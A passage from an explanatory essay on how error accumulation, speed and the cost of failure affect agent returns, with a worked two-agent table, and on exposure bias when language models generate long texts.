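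Return also combines skill with speed and risk. In another invented example, two agents earn a point for each job they complete within 20 minutes. One takes a minute per job and succeeds 90% of the time, and the other takes two minutes and succeeds 99% of the time:

| | Fast agent | Careful agent |
|---|---|---|
| A failure costs only that job | 18.0 points | 9.9 points |
| A failure ends the episode | 7.9 points | 9.5 points |

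The two agents swap ranks, though neither has become better or worse at the job. A shift that makes failures more serious, such as moving from a simulator to a real kitchen, could scatter the points on a plot in the same way.

Normalizing returns, as the Procgen studies do, doesn't separate these ingredients. Foster and colleagues assume that total reward lies between 0 and a fixed $R$, so that longer tasks don't look worse merely because they have more steps. This assumption helps in studying the effect of task length, but it gives no reason to expect a straight line after a probit transformation.

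Success rates can be plotted on a probit axis, but if errors accumulate as in the 50-step example, the natural axis is $\log(-\log S)$, where $S$ is the success rate. A shift that multiplies every error rate by $m$ then moves all agents by the same amount, $\log m$, and the line has a slope of 1. For returns other than success rates, it is probably better to report success, speed and serious failures separately.

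### Which of these reasons apply to long texts

A language model that writes a long answer is also acting over many steps, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. During pretraining it mostly continues text written by people, but in use it continues its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Ross and colleagues cite a proof that in sequence prediction too, when a model learns from correct earlier outputs and then has to rely on its own, the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the sequence's length.

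The pretraining losses compared earlier don't have this problem. Researchers measure them on existing text, so every model predicts the same tokens after the same words, just as image classifiers all label the same pictures. This may be partly why loss curves are so regular.

Accumulating errors matter when one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, as it can in a long proof or program. They matter less when the model can check its work or when readers would tolerate a weak sentence. In small text-generation experiments by Foster and colleagues, how well a model imitated its expert depended little on length, although the results were less clear than for the walking task and the Atari game.

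The epistemic POMDP is relevant when a model gets feedback and can try again, as in the card game where reinforcement learning helped much more with ten attempts than with one. With a single attempt and no feedback, a model can't learn from a wrong answer. The scaling problem doesn't affect most text benchmarks, because they mark each answer right or wrong or give it a bounded score such as F1.

Most of the close linear trends for text come from tasks with very short outputs, such as SQuAD and MNLI, where a model's early mistakes have little chance to cause later ones.
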